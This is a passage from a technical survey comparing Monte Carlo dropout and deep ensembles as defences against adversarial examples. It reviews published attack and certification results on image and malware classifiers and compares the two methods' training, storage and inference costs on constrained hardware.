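| Carlini-Wagner | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

The entropy term, which by itself has much the same effect as training on softened labels, accounts for about 20 of the 24 points gained under PGD. The ensemble members do become more diverse with that term alone, but the figures are weak evidence that spreading wrong labels among them helps.

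### How the ADP result failed

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examines thirteen recently published defences, including ADP, and circumvents all of them. Nearly all the original papers had tried some form of adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that the developers had badly used tools that were already good enough for a proper test.

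They sorted the failures by cause. Some evaluations attacked only part of the defence, and others used a loss function that could be maximised without fooling the model. The only problem they list for ADP is how the attack was optimised, which covers the choice of algorithm and settings such as the number of steps and restarts. The original attack had a suitable objective, but its search was too weak.

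The settings in the ADP paper fit that diagnosis. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so any reversal along the way left the attack short of the full budget, as in the tests by Strauss and colleagues. The paper's MNIST results also suggest that the attacks stopped too early. At a budget of 0.15, the ADP ensemble's accuracy was 73.6% under iterated FGSM and 41.0% under PGD. As the paper defines them, the two attacks differ only in that PGD starts from a random point near the image, and a completed search would not depend so heavily on its starting point. For the plain ensemble, the same change of starting point lowered accuracy from 12.2% to 6.3%.

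Even under ten-step attacks, ADP's benefit did not carry over well to harder data. On CIFAR-100, under PGD with a budget of 0.02, Huang and colleagues measured 10.90% accuracy for ADP and 2.88% for a plain ensemble. On Tiny-ImageNet, ADP scored 3.81% and the plain ensemble 5.30%. The ADP paper had partly predicted this, since having more classes leaves less probability for each wrong label and makes the diversity term harder to train.

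Tramèr and colleagues argue that a developer who says diversity training helps must show it with a strong adaptive attack, which the ADP paper had not done. They don't claim that the techniques they broke are worthless.

### Pushing the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi aimed at the quantity called r in the linear illustration, the cosine between members' gradients. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

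GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

where gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the input. It serves as a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members. During training, they added half of GAL to the members' average cross-entropy loss. They also replaced the standard ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, with "leaky" ones that keep a small slope there. Ordinary ReLU units make many entries of the gradient exactly zero, which blocks the training signal from GAL.

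The five-member ensembles were tested only against transfer attacks. The strongest attack on the GAL-trained ResNet-20 ensemble was ten-step iterated FGSM with momentum. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, it left the plain ensemble with 10.2% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At 0.09, their accuracies were 6.3% and 11.7%. GAL training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

A simpler method, training the members on FGSM examples made against a separate, fixed network, did better in the same test. It scored 66.5% at the smaller budget and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. Adding GAL raised the score to 74.1%.

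If an ensemble has five linear members with gradients of equal length, the averaged gradient is zero when every pair has a cosine of −0.25. However, a linear classifier with a zero averaged gradient gives every input the same score, so it can't classify anything. The gradients of neural networks can cancel near the training images only if they stop cancelling somewhere else, and a white-box attacker can move step by step towards those places.

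Huang and colleagues tested a similar penalty, on the sum of the cosines between all pairs of members' gradients, against white-box attacks. On CIFAR-100, with three members and ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.02, the penalty alone gave a robust accuracy of 2.45%, no better than the plain ensemble's 2.88%. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.01, far below the 0.5 that Kariyappa and Qureshi used, so a larger weight might have had more effect.

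The same paper reports a much larger gain from a special form of dropout during training. The dropout method sorts the units in each network's last hidden layer by how strongly they respond. Each ensemble member mostly keeps the units in a different range of response strengths, so the members have to rely on different features. The method raised robust accuracy to 22.43%, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 29.88%.

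The 29.88% figure may also fall under stronger attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the strongest of those tried on the plain CIFAR-100 ensemble and reduced its accuracy to 0.38%, but it left the new ensemble with 53.63%, well above the PGD figure. As in the Defensive Dropout results, that reversal suggests hidden gradients. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with longer attacks, but extended PGD only from 10 steps to 30. That may be too few, since the plain pair tested by Grefenstette and colleagues still looked robust at 20 steps.

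### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

*DVERGE* argues that neither wrong-label probabilities nor gradient angles measure what matters, which is whether an adversarial example for one member also fools another. It trains on such examples directly:

1. Train all the members on clean images.
2. Pick a training image x and an unrelated image xₛ with label yₛ.
3. For each member j, search within the perturbation budget around xₛ for an image x′ⱼ that produces nearly the same values as x in one of j's hidden layers. A person still sees xₛ, but member j treats the image much as it treats x.
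4. Train every other member to give x′ⱼ the label yₛ.
5. Repeat with new images, choosing a new hidden layer in each pass through the data.

Member i therefore minimises

Σ L(θᵢ, x′ⱼ, yₛ), summed over all members j other than i

An earlier version of the loss subtracted a diversity score from ordinary cross-entropy. That score has no upper limit, so training could increase it indefinitely without the networks learning to classify. The final version avoids this by giving every altered image a correct label to learn.

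This method resembles adversarial training, except that no member trains on examples made against itself. Each member can therefore keep its own weaknesses as long as the others don't share them. Small patterns that people can't see often help classify clean images, so letting each member rely on different ones reduces clean accuracy less than removing them all.

The same omission limits the defence. *DVERGE* claims robustness mainly against transfer attacks. Each member remains easy to fool, and an attacker who has all the weights can attack the members together. For white-box robustness, the paper combines its loss with adversarial training. Even without that addition, the extra searches mean the method needs about as much compute to train as adversarial training.

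### Averaging adversarially trained networks

Grefenstette and colleagues compared three ways to use twice as many weights on CIFAR-10. They widened a single network, averaged two networks that were adversarially trained separately, or trained two networks together. Only the separately trained pair is a deep ensemble in the usual sense. For joint training, they attacked the averaged prediction with seven steps of iterated FGSM and updated both networks to lower the loss of that average on both clean and attacked images.

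The table gives accuracy on clean images and under white-box attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Iterated FGSM, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair, no adversarial training | 95% | 38% | 2% | 13% |
| One network | 84% | 45% | 44% | 46% |
| One wider network, about twice the weights | 85% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | not given | not given | 47% | 49% |
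| Two networks trained together | 87% | 52% | 52% | 55% |

The single adversarially trained network beat the plain pair by 42 points under the long PGD attack. Its accuracy barely changed between 20 and 500 steps, which suggests that the attack had nearly converged.

Averaging two separately trained networks added three points under PGD, as much as making one network wider. Under iterated FGSM, the pair beat the wider network by two points. A defender who can double the number of weights would therefore gain little from choosing a deep ensemble over a bigger model, at least at this size. Training the networks jointly helped more, beating the wider network by five points under PGD and eight under iterated FGSM.

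Joint training seems to work by making the members specialise. Grefenstette and colleagues trained four networks together and then tested each one alone. On clean images, the members scored between 49.0% and 79.1%, while the ensemble scored 87.6%. Under the strongest attack tried, the members scored between 23.7% and 43.9%, and the ensemble 49.7%. One possible explanation they give, but don't test, is that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, so it counts for more in the average there.

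The 49.7% came from an unusually careful attack. Grefenstette and colleagues used each member's logits in case confident outputs were masking the gradient. Their loss was the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong-class logit, averaged across members. This worked slightly better than attacking a random member at each step, and much better than concentrating on the member with the highest adversarial loss. They doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at about 100. When they also changed the ensemble to average logits, so that the attack matched the prediction rule exactly, accuracy was 48.7%.

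The same four-member ensemble had scored 52% under 20-step PGD. The jointly trained pair also scored 52%, but the paper gives no result for the pair under the logit attack, and that attack might reduce the pair's five-point lead. The trained models were also selected by their accuracy on attacked test images, which probably raises all the scores a little.

These figures are from 2018, and training methods for single networks have improved since. One CIFAR-10 network that Scionis and colleagues tested in July 2026 kept about 57.5% at the same budget under attacks of up to 12,000 queries. That is higher than any ensemble in the table, so the training method can matter more than averaging. This result doesn't show whether averaging several networks of that quality would still add a few points.

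### What a proof can guarantee

All the figures so far are upper limits. Certification gives a lower limit by proving, for a particular image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label.

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, extended certification from single networks to ensembles. An averaged ensemble is one large network whose final layer takes the mean, so they could apply Wong and Kolter's existing certification method. The method finds a larger, simpler region that contains every output the allowed perturbations could produce, and certifies the image if the correct class scores highest everywhere in that region. It never certifies an image whose classification an allowed perturbation could change, but it may fail to certify a safe one.

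They also considered a unanimity rule, which accepts a label only if all the members agree and otherwise rejects the image. Certifying the average guarantees that this rule won't accept a wrong label under any allowed perturbation. If the correct class has a higher average score than each wrong class, then for each wrong class at least one member must score the correct class higher, so the members can't all choose that wrong class.

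The experiments used MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Jonas and Evans trained each ensemble member to be robust on images of certain digits. In the ten-member ensemble, each network was responsible for one digit.

| Members | Certified, averaging | Clean error, averaging | Certified, unanimity | Clean error, unanimity | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
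| 2 | 78.1% | 3.0% | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 1.7% | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 1.5% | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

The improvement from one member to five is large, and future attacks cannot overturn it, as they could the results for ADP. Going from five to ten adds almost nothing. The gain comes from specialisation, because a small network can protect two digits better than it can protect ten. The network assigned to 0 and 5 had a certified accuracy of 88.0% on those digits. A deep ensemble lacks this source of improvement because its members differ only in their random starting weights. The specialised ensembles also had several times as many weights as the single network they were compared with.

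A certificate for the unanimity rule guarantees only that the members will not all agree on a wrong label. An attacker may still be able to make them disagree and so force the system to reject a legitimate image. With ten members, the rule already rejects almost one in ten clean digits, and harder datasets would probably produce more disagreement.

Majority voting was much harder to certify. Jonas and Evans tried to certify each member separately, then checked whether more than half were robust on the same image. With five specialists, they could certify almost nothing because only one was responsible for each digit.

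The networks had just two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and the method did not scale to larger models. An exact alternative was slower still, and sometimes failed to finish within 240 seconds per image on two simpler networks. Even so, it certified the average of the two for more images than either network alone at every distance tested. Neither method covers ensembles that behave randomly, such as MC dropout with new masks on each query. A dropout model with permanently fixed masks could in principle be certified in the same way.

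## Which does better when both face the same attacks?

Only a few studies attack MC dropout and deep ensembles in the same way, and they don't settle which method keeps more labels correct. None meets the standard of the protocol above, because none combines equal architectures and training with an adaptive attack on each method's averaged prediction. Results conflict on which method's uncertainty gives better warning of an attack. A deep ensemble's confidence stayed more reliable than dropout's against a one-step attack with a tiny budget, but a longer attack reduced the ensemble's uncertainty more than dropout's. With larger budgets, attackers made both methods' uncertainty misleading.

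### Malware detectors under a transfer attack

The most complete comparison of the two methods' predicted labels is in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), which covers Android malware detection. Li, Qiu and colleagues built an MC dropout version and a deep ensemble version of each of four detectors that classify apps as malicious or benign. The dropout versions averaged ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.4, and the ensembles averaged ten networks, so both methods used the same number of passes.

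To create the attacks, the researchers trained a separate small network on the same kind of features as DeepDrebin, one of the four detectors. They computed changes that fooled this network and rebuilt 1,100 malicious apps to match. Instead of a norm bound, the attacker was limited by the requirement that each app still work. One attack combines several gradient methods. The other, mimicry, makes a malicious app's features resemble those of benign apps. The table gives the share of attacked apps that each model still recognised as malicious.

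| Detector | Attack | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Gradient | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Mimicry | 66.09% | 69.18% | 64.82% |
| MultimodalNN | Gradient | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Mimicry | 87.64% | 85.64% | 88.09% |
| DeepDroid | Gradient | 85.45% | 93.55% | 90.64% |
| | Mimicry | 86.09% | 90.18% | 89.55% |
| Droidetec | Gradient | 66.03% | 67.30% | 80.87% |
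| | Mimicry | 88.80% | 93.17% | 96.17% |

Dropout leads in three of the eight rows, the ensemble leads in three, and both score zero in the other two. Most of the gaps are small. With 1,100 apps, sampling error alone gives most of these figures a 95% margin of error of two or three points. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

The exception is the ensemble's lead of 13.6 points on Droidetec, which is too large to come from the choice of apps. But Li and colleagues didn't find an effective way to build adversarial apps against Droidetec, so an attack aimed at it could change the result. The DeepDroid results are weaker evidence, because DeepDroid reads sequences of low-level instructions, which the attacker's network didn't use. With dropout, DeepDroid recognised more of the attacked apps (93.55%) than of the originals (92.55%). Its results therefore mostly measure how well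 each version withstands the side effects of an attack on a different network.

The rows with zeros show more about whether uncertainty can warn of an attack. In both rows, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 1.000, the maximum, for both dropout and the ensemble, so the models gave the attacked apps almost no chance of being malicious. An average probability that close to zero requires all the members to agree, so a detector based on disagreement would have missed these apps too. The attacker didn't have the models' weights, and Li and colleagues conclude that predictive uncertainty can't cope with this kind of attack.

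### Two comparisons on images

Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, attacked both methods with PGD on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Their networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The dropout model used a rate of 0.5, and the ensemble had five members. The ensemble was more accurate than the dropout model on clean images, at 98.5% against 97.8% on MNIST and 90.5% against 88.6% on FashionMNIST.

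The paper reports attacks on 1,000 test images in each of ten repetitions, but gives the robust accuracies only as curves. The text doesn't rank dropout against the ensemble, but concludes that neither was as robust as two other random networks, which draw every weight from a continuous distribution. The appendix with this comparison gives neither the number of dropout passes nor the number of masks used for each gradient.

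The number of masks used to compute each gradient could matter a great deal. In Däubener and Fischer's main experiment, the two other random networks became less robust when the attack computed each gradient from 5 or 100 draws instead of one. They kept some advantage over an ordinary network, but only for perturbations up to about 0.2. An attack that used one mask per gradient would favour dropout over an ensemble in the same way.

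*Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020) compares a defence it calls stochastic dropout with an ensemble trained with ADP, the diversity method that Tramèr and colleagues later broke. The comparison uses a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attacks include DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes, and EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

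| Attack | No defence | ADP ensemble | Stochastic dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.4% | 70.2% | 58.5% |
| PGD | 36.4% | 61.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 20.3% | 56.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.7% | 52.0% | 53.4% |
| EAD | 26.2% | 61.9% | 38.1% |

Dropout's only large lead is under DeepFool, and this may be an artefact of how DeepFool works. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary of the network it attacks, where a new dropout mask can undo the attack, as with Defensive Dropout. The other attacks were weak enough that an undefended network kept 36.4% accuracy under PGD and 41.7% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

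Such a ranking can easily change with the number of sampled models the attacker uses. The paper's own defence, which samples layers at random, had a PGD accuracy of 70.9% when the attacker used one sampled model, well above ADP's 61.7%. When the attacker used 15, its accuracy fell to 60.2%, slightly below ADP's. The paper doesn't report this test for stochastic dropout. ADP is also a poor stand-in for a plain deep ensemble, because its members train together.

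### How adversarial training confuses the comparison

MC dropout appeared to do best in a 2018 test of evidential deep learning, a method that trains one network to output a measure of its own uncertainty. The test used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and attacked each model with FGSM computed from that model's own weights. On MNIST, dropout had the highest accuracy under attack of all the methods shown, but it was still overconfident when it was wrong.

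The deep ensemble appeared in the test's clean-data results but was left out of the attack results for fairness, because only its members had trained on adversarial examples. Dropout therefore came first among models without adversarial training, which is no evidence that it beats a deep ensemble.

Networks trained on FGSM examples do much better against FGSM, so if the comparison had included an adversarially trained ensemble and it had won, nobody could have told whether the averaging or the training was responsible.

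Separating the two effects requires four models: a dropout network and an ensemble, each with and without adversarial training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran a related control when they introduced deep ensembles, training one version on random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. It did worse on clean images, so the benefit of adversarial training didn't come only from added noise. They didn't repeat the comparison under attack.

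### Where dropout is confidently wrong

For a warning to work, the model must be uncertain about images unlike its training data. Smith and Gal mapped where MC dropout is uncertain and found gaps. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each MNIST digit to a point on a plane and can turn any point back into an image. They then converted points across the whole plane into images, ran each through a dropout network, and plotted the mutual information.

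Close to the real digits, the map looked sensible. Further away, it had regions called "holes", where the images were nonsense but the network still classified them with confidence. It classified one meaningless shape as a 2, for example. Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout sampling sub-networks only from around one trained solution, which misses other solutions that fit the training data equally well but would give different answers there.

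*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a network without holes has limited confidence away from its training data. The proof covers an ideal Bayesian network with two classes that perfectly classifies its training images, which include every variation that should keep the same label, such as a shifted digit. Suppose the mutual information is above 0.325 everywhere except close to those images. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it is above 0.325 there too. A two-class prediction has an entropy of 0.325 when its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so the network can't be more than 90% confident away from the training data.

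The guarantee rules out confident errors, but an attacker could still change the label at low confidence. A single region where the network is confident when it should be uncertain is enough to break the guarantee. The paper doesn't claim that any real network meets the conditions, and it reports failures of dropout uncertainty on MNIST.

Smith and Gal's remedy combines both methods. They trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled all their passes. The mutual information of the pool splits into two parts:

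I(pool) = I(between networks) + average I(within each network)

The first part measures disagreement between the networks' averaged predictions, and the second measures disagreement between the passes of a single network. Suppose an image falls in a hole where one dropout network is certain it is a 2 and another is certain it is a 7. Each network's passes agree, so the second part is zero, but the first is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and a detector would flag the image. If both networks are certain it is a 2, both parts are zero and pooling the networks doesn't help.

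On the map, combining even a small group of dropout networks filled in some of the holes. However, this evidence is only visual, and Smith and Gal didn't attack the combined model. An attacker would look for holes that its networks share. Smith and Gal also caution that the combined model approximates the full Bayesian average only if the possible solutions are about equally likely and training reaches each of them about equally often.

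One attack test used a single dropout network with 20 passes on photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one up to 73% of the time. Predictive entropy did so as little as 4% of the time, so in the worst case it nearly always ranked the attacked image as safer. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the test's code and saw no benefit after correcting them.

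The published success rates also don't support Smith and Gal's conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack. At the smaller of their two budgets, iterated FGSM changed the label of 90.0% of images with dropout on and 75.7% with it off.

### An attack that corrupts confidence and keeps the label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked systems that accept a model's confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. Their attack, called ACE, makes correct predictions look doubtful and wrong ones look safe. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing. It works as follows:

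1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to the image, and take its sign, as in FGSM.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.

The attacker needs the true label of each image, or a good guess at it.

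Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by sorting ImageNet photographs by the model's confidence in its predictions, from highest to lowest. They computed the error rate among the top 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, then averaged these rates to get a score, where lower is better. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the score would equal the model's ordinary error rate, so a higher score means that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

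The ensembles used ResNet-50 networks and the dropout models used two other architectures, so their raw scores aren't comparable. The table includes a single network of each architecture as a baseline. All the results are for white-box attacks. The dropout rows use 30 passes and an attack computed with dropout off, which was stronger at both budgets than the other attack tested.

| Model | Ordinary error rate | Score, no attack | Score, ε = 0.0005 | Score, ε = 0.005 |
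|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| One MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2 with MC dropout | 28.3% | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| One VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% |
| VGG16 with MC dropout | 26.7% | 8.6% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

At the smaller budget, the ensemble's score was 42% lower than a single network's, while dropout's was 8% to 9% lower. The ensemble's score of 15.5% was below its error rate of 22.4%, so its confidence was still somewhat informative, but dropout's confidence was already misleading.

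Adding networks improved the ensemble, lowering its score at that budget from 17.7% with three networks to 15.5% with five and 13.4% with ten. Increasing the number of dropout passes from 10 to 30 changed the dropout score by at most 0.1 percentage points on either architecture.

However, ε = 0.0005 is about an eighth of one of the 255 brightness steps. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the attacked image would remove the perturbation. At ε = 0.005, or 1.3 steps, all six models had misleading confidence. The ensemble scored 52.3%, close to the 55.9% it would score if an attacker could rank every error above every correct prediction.

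The ensemble also did better against perturbations computed on other networks. At ε = 0.005, its score was 36% lower than a single ResNet-50's when the attacker used a different group of ResNet-50s. For dropout, the reduction was 9% to 10%. Both comparisons used a single attack step, and Galil and El-Yaniv expect repeated steps to do more damage.

### Do more dropout passes weaken the attack?

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked dropout directly, by computing the gradient of its predictive entropy over all the passes. They report that this attack became weaker as the number of passes rose, but their figures barely support this. The table shows the scores under the direct attack, and a lower score means a weaker attack.

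| Architecture and budget | 10 passes | 30 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ε = 0.0005 | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| MobileNetV2, ε = 0.005 | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| VGG16, ε = 0.0005 | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| VGG16, ε = 0.005 | 52.1% | 43.4% |

Only the last row shows a clear fall, and two other measures of the quality of the probabilities hardly changed there. With dropout off during the attack, the figure for the same architecture and budget rose from 40.8% with 10 passes to 50.3% with 30. This evidence doesn't support relying on extra passes for protection.

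The attack with dropout off did more damage than the direct attack at ε = 0.0005 on both architectures. The gap was wider when the variance across passes served as the confidence score. At ε = 0.005 on MobileNetV2, the direct attack on the variance gave a score of 45.3%, and the attack with dropout off gave 62.4%. Testing with only the direct attack would have made dropout's variance seem much harder to corrupt than it was.

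### Attacks that minimise uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues came to the opposite ranking. They attacked MC dropout and ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, using ResNets of three sizes. The dropout networks had rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 during training, and another version had dropout added afterwards. The attacker wanted low uncertainty and didn't care whether the label was right. Each attack used 150 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of up to 8/255, and averaged 30 masks per step against dropout. They compared three objectives:

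- The minimum-variance attack lowers the logarithm of the variance across members.
- The auto-target attack raises the average probability of the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack raises the average probability of the class the model already favours, whether it is right or wrong.

The stabilising attack was the most effective against dropout. It is easier to carry out than the auto-target attack because it does not have to cross a decision boundary. The members disagree near the boundary, so uncertainty rises before it falls. An attack that stops at the first wrong label therefore leaves an image with high uncertainty, which helps explain why the Feinman detector did well against such attacks.

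Ledda and colleagues, who report their results in plots and orders of magnitude, found that the ensemble and the networks trained with dropout started with similar uncertainty. At the full budget, all the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶, while the dropout networks' variance fell to about 10⁻⁴. They conclude that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested and that MC dropout tended to be the most robust.

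The hundredfold difference in variance is a tenfold difference in standard deviation, from about 0.001 to about 0.01. When Carlini and Wagner tested the Feinman detector, they used a variance threshold of 0.02, which is 200 times the larger of the two variances here, 10⁻⁴. At that threshold, the attacked images would have passed as safe with both models. A defender needs to know the detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms on clean images, which can't be worked out from the size of the variance alone.

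Their second test comes closer to this. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had never learned, and rejected the most uncertain images first. Without an attack, every method tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the attacker lowered the uncertainty of the unfamiliar images, the models began to reject CIFAR-10 images before them. Dropout trained into the network resisted the attacks best, mainly because the minimum-variance attack worked less well on it, though the stabilising attack did more damage.

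### Is dropout's uncertainty sturdier, or its gradient noisier?

The two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after one small attack step, while Ledda and colleagues measured how far 150 steps could reduce uncertainty. Dropout may have done better in the longer attack because its sub-networks are hard to bring into agreement. Alternatively, the attack may have failed to find perturbations that would make them agree, because the gradient changed with every draw of masks.

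Some evidence suggests that noisy gradients weakened the attack on dropout. Ledda and colleagues computed every gradient with dropout on and don't report an attack with it off. Attacking with dropout off worked better in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests on variance, and turning off the randomness also broke stochastic activation pruning after an attack with sampled gradients had failed. The attack on HMC in the 2018 paper on idealised models may have had the same problem. It drew a single new network for each gradient and did little better than random noise. When Feng and colleagues later drew ten networks per step, HMC lost nearly all its accuracy on MNIST, though the two tests used different data and budgets.

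Noise may not be the full explanation. The attack used 30 masks and drew new ones 150 times. In the linear illustration, averaging 30 sub-networks' gradients recovers 98% of the best possible step when the cosine between the gradients is 0.5. Galil and El-Yaniv's finding that attacking the ordinary class probabilities worked better than attacking the confidence score directly may also have little to do with noise, because the class probabilities may just be easier to attack. The same was true for SelectiveNet, which has a built-in rejection score and used no random masks in their test.

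The scoring also put the ensemble at a disadvantage. The attacker made five networks agree, and Ledda and colleagues then measured the agreement of those same five. For dropout, the attacker worked on 30 masks at a time, and they computed the score from 100 passes with random masks. An attacker can fit an attack closely to five fixed networks, but not to masks drawn after the attack is finished.

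Four changes to the experiment would separate these explanations.

| Change | Result if noise or new masks explain dropout's lead | Result if its sub-networks resist agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the masks per step from 30 until the variance stops falling | Dropout's variance approaches the ensemble's | It levels off well above the ensemble's |
| Attack with dropout off, then score with it on | The variance falls well below 10⁻⁴ | It stays near 10⁻⁴ |
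| Fix five masks, attack them, and score on the same five | The variance falls to about 10⁻⁶ | It stays near 10⁻⁴ |
| Score the attacked images on five new ensemble networks | The ensemble's variance rises to dropout's level or higher | It stays near 10⁻⁶ |

Fixing the masks is the most direct of these tests, because it removes all randomness without changing the trained network. It also gives both methods five members. If five fixed sub-networks still disagreed with each other more than five independent networks did after a long attack, dropout would have a real advantage. That would be surprising, because dropout sub-networks make more similar predictions than independent networks do on clean images.

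## What does each cost on constrained hardware?

With the same network architecture, MC dropout needs less training and storage than a deep ensemble. It often takes longer to predict, because it typically uses many more passes than an ensemble has members. On a phone or a battery-powered camera, the more practical method depends on which resource is most limited and whether the hardware can process many passes together.

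### Training, storage, time and energy

Suppose a network has 11 million weights, about as many as a ResNet-18, and each takes 8 bits.

| | One network | MC dropout, 5 passes | MC dropout, 30 passes | Deep ensemble, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stored weights | 11 MB | 11 MB | 11 MB | 55 MB |
| Forward passes per prediction | 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

Thirty dropout passes take six times the computation of a five-member ensemble at inference. With five passes the computation is equal, and dropout still needs less storage and training.

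Training usually happens on a server, so it doesn't burden the device, but adversarial training can require much more computation. With seven-step PGD, each training step needs about eight gradient computations instead of one, so training five members this way takes about 40 times as much computation as training one ordinary network. Updating the ensemble also means sending each device 55 MB instead of 11 MB.

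On the smallest devices, storage can determine which method is feasible. A microcontroller with 1 MB for weights can hold a single 300 KB network for Monte Carlo dropout, or an ensemble of three such networks, but not an ensemble of five.

Energy is average power multiplied by time. It depends on how much arithmetic the chip does and how much data it moves, because fetching a weight from external memory takes far more energy than multiplying by it.

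Time and energy depend mostly on the number of passes, and how many are needed depends on their purpose. Däubener and Fischer found practically the same robust accuracy with one dropout pass as with a hundred, so a defender who only wants a label can run the network once with dropout off. The extra passes are mainly useful for estimating uncertainty.

Estimates of how many passes that takes vary widely. Carlini and Wagner saw little change in the dropout-variance detector above 20 passes. Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, in *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (2024), put the usual number at about 100 and cite a six-layer network that needed 94. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used dropout to find wrongly labelled pixels in images of the retina. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.811 with five passes to 0.836 with ten, but only to 0.838 with thirty. The right number varies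 by network, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

### Two measurements on graphics processors

Dutta, Nizar and colleagues (2024) measured training, storage and time together in *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis*. Their networks draw a picture of simulation data, such as a flame or a hurricane, from a chosen viewing angle. They used 100 dropout passes and 20 ensemble members because the results stopped changing at about those numbers.

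| Dataset | Method | Training | Storage | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | MC dropout | 17.7 hours | 72 MB | 0.077 s |
| | Deep ensemble | 235.4 hours | 1,440 MB | 0.032 s |
| Hurricane | MC dropout | 17.6 hours | 72 MB | 0.077 s |
| | Deep ensemble | 239.1 hours | 1,440 MB | 0.031 s |
| Asteroid impact | MC dropout | 17.9 hours | 72 MB | 0.085 s |
| | Deep ensemble | 164.1 hours | 1,440 MB | 0.025 s |

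Dropout needed a twentieth of the ensemble's storage but took more than twice as long, because it ran 100 passes to the ensemble's 20. Each dropout pass was faster, at 0.8 milliseconds against 1.6 on the combustion data, so 20 dropout passes would have taken about half as long as the ensemble. The ensemble's images were closer to the correct ones on all three datasets. Dutta and colleagues consider the delay minor and recommend dropout where resources are tight. That is reasonable for a scientist looking at one image at a time, but not for a camera that must classify every frame.

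Maganti got the opposite ranking on a single GPU. Five ensemble members took 3.90 seconds per image, while 30 dropout passes took 2.65 seconds in one table and 1.42 in another. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ensemble's time is also longer than expected, since one ordinary pass took 0.08 seconds and five should take about 0.4. Most of the 3.90 seconds must have gone to something other than arithmetic, perhaps loading each network's weights, and a different program might avoid this overhead.

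### Batching and memory traffic

A processor can run several inputs through a network as a batch, fetching each layer's weights once and applying them to every input. MC dropout suits this well because all its passes use the same stored weights. The batch is 30 copies of one image, each with its own mask. The members of a deep ensemble have different weights, so the processor must fetch all five sets for every image.

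The effect can reverse the ranking. The table compares the same 11 MB network on a slow processor, which needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic per pass, and a fast accelerator, which needs 0.2 milliseconds. In both cases, weights load from memory at 5 GB per second while the arithmetic runs, so the slower of the two determines the time. All these speeds are invented.

| | Weights fetched | Time, slow processor | Time, fast accelerator |
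|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dropout passes, one at a time | 330 MB | 300 ms | 66 ms |
| 30 dropout passes in one batch | 11 MB | 300 ms | 6 ms |
| 5 ensemble members | 55 MB | 50 ms | 11 ms |

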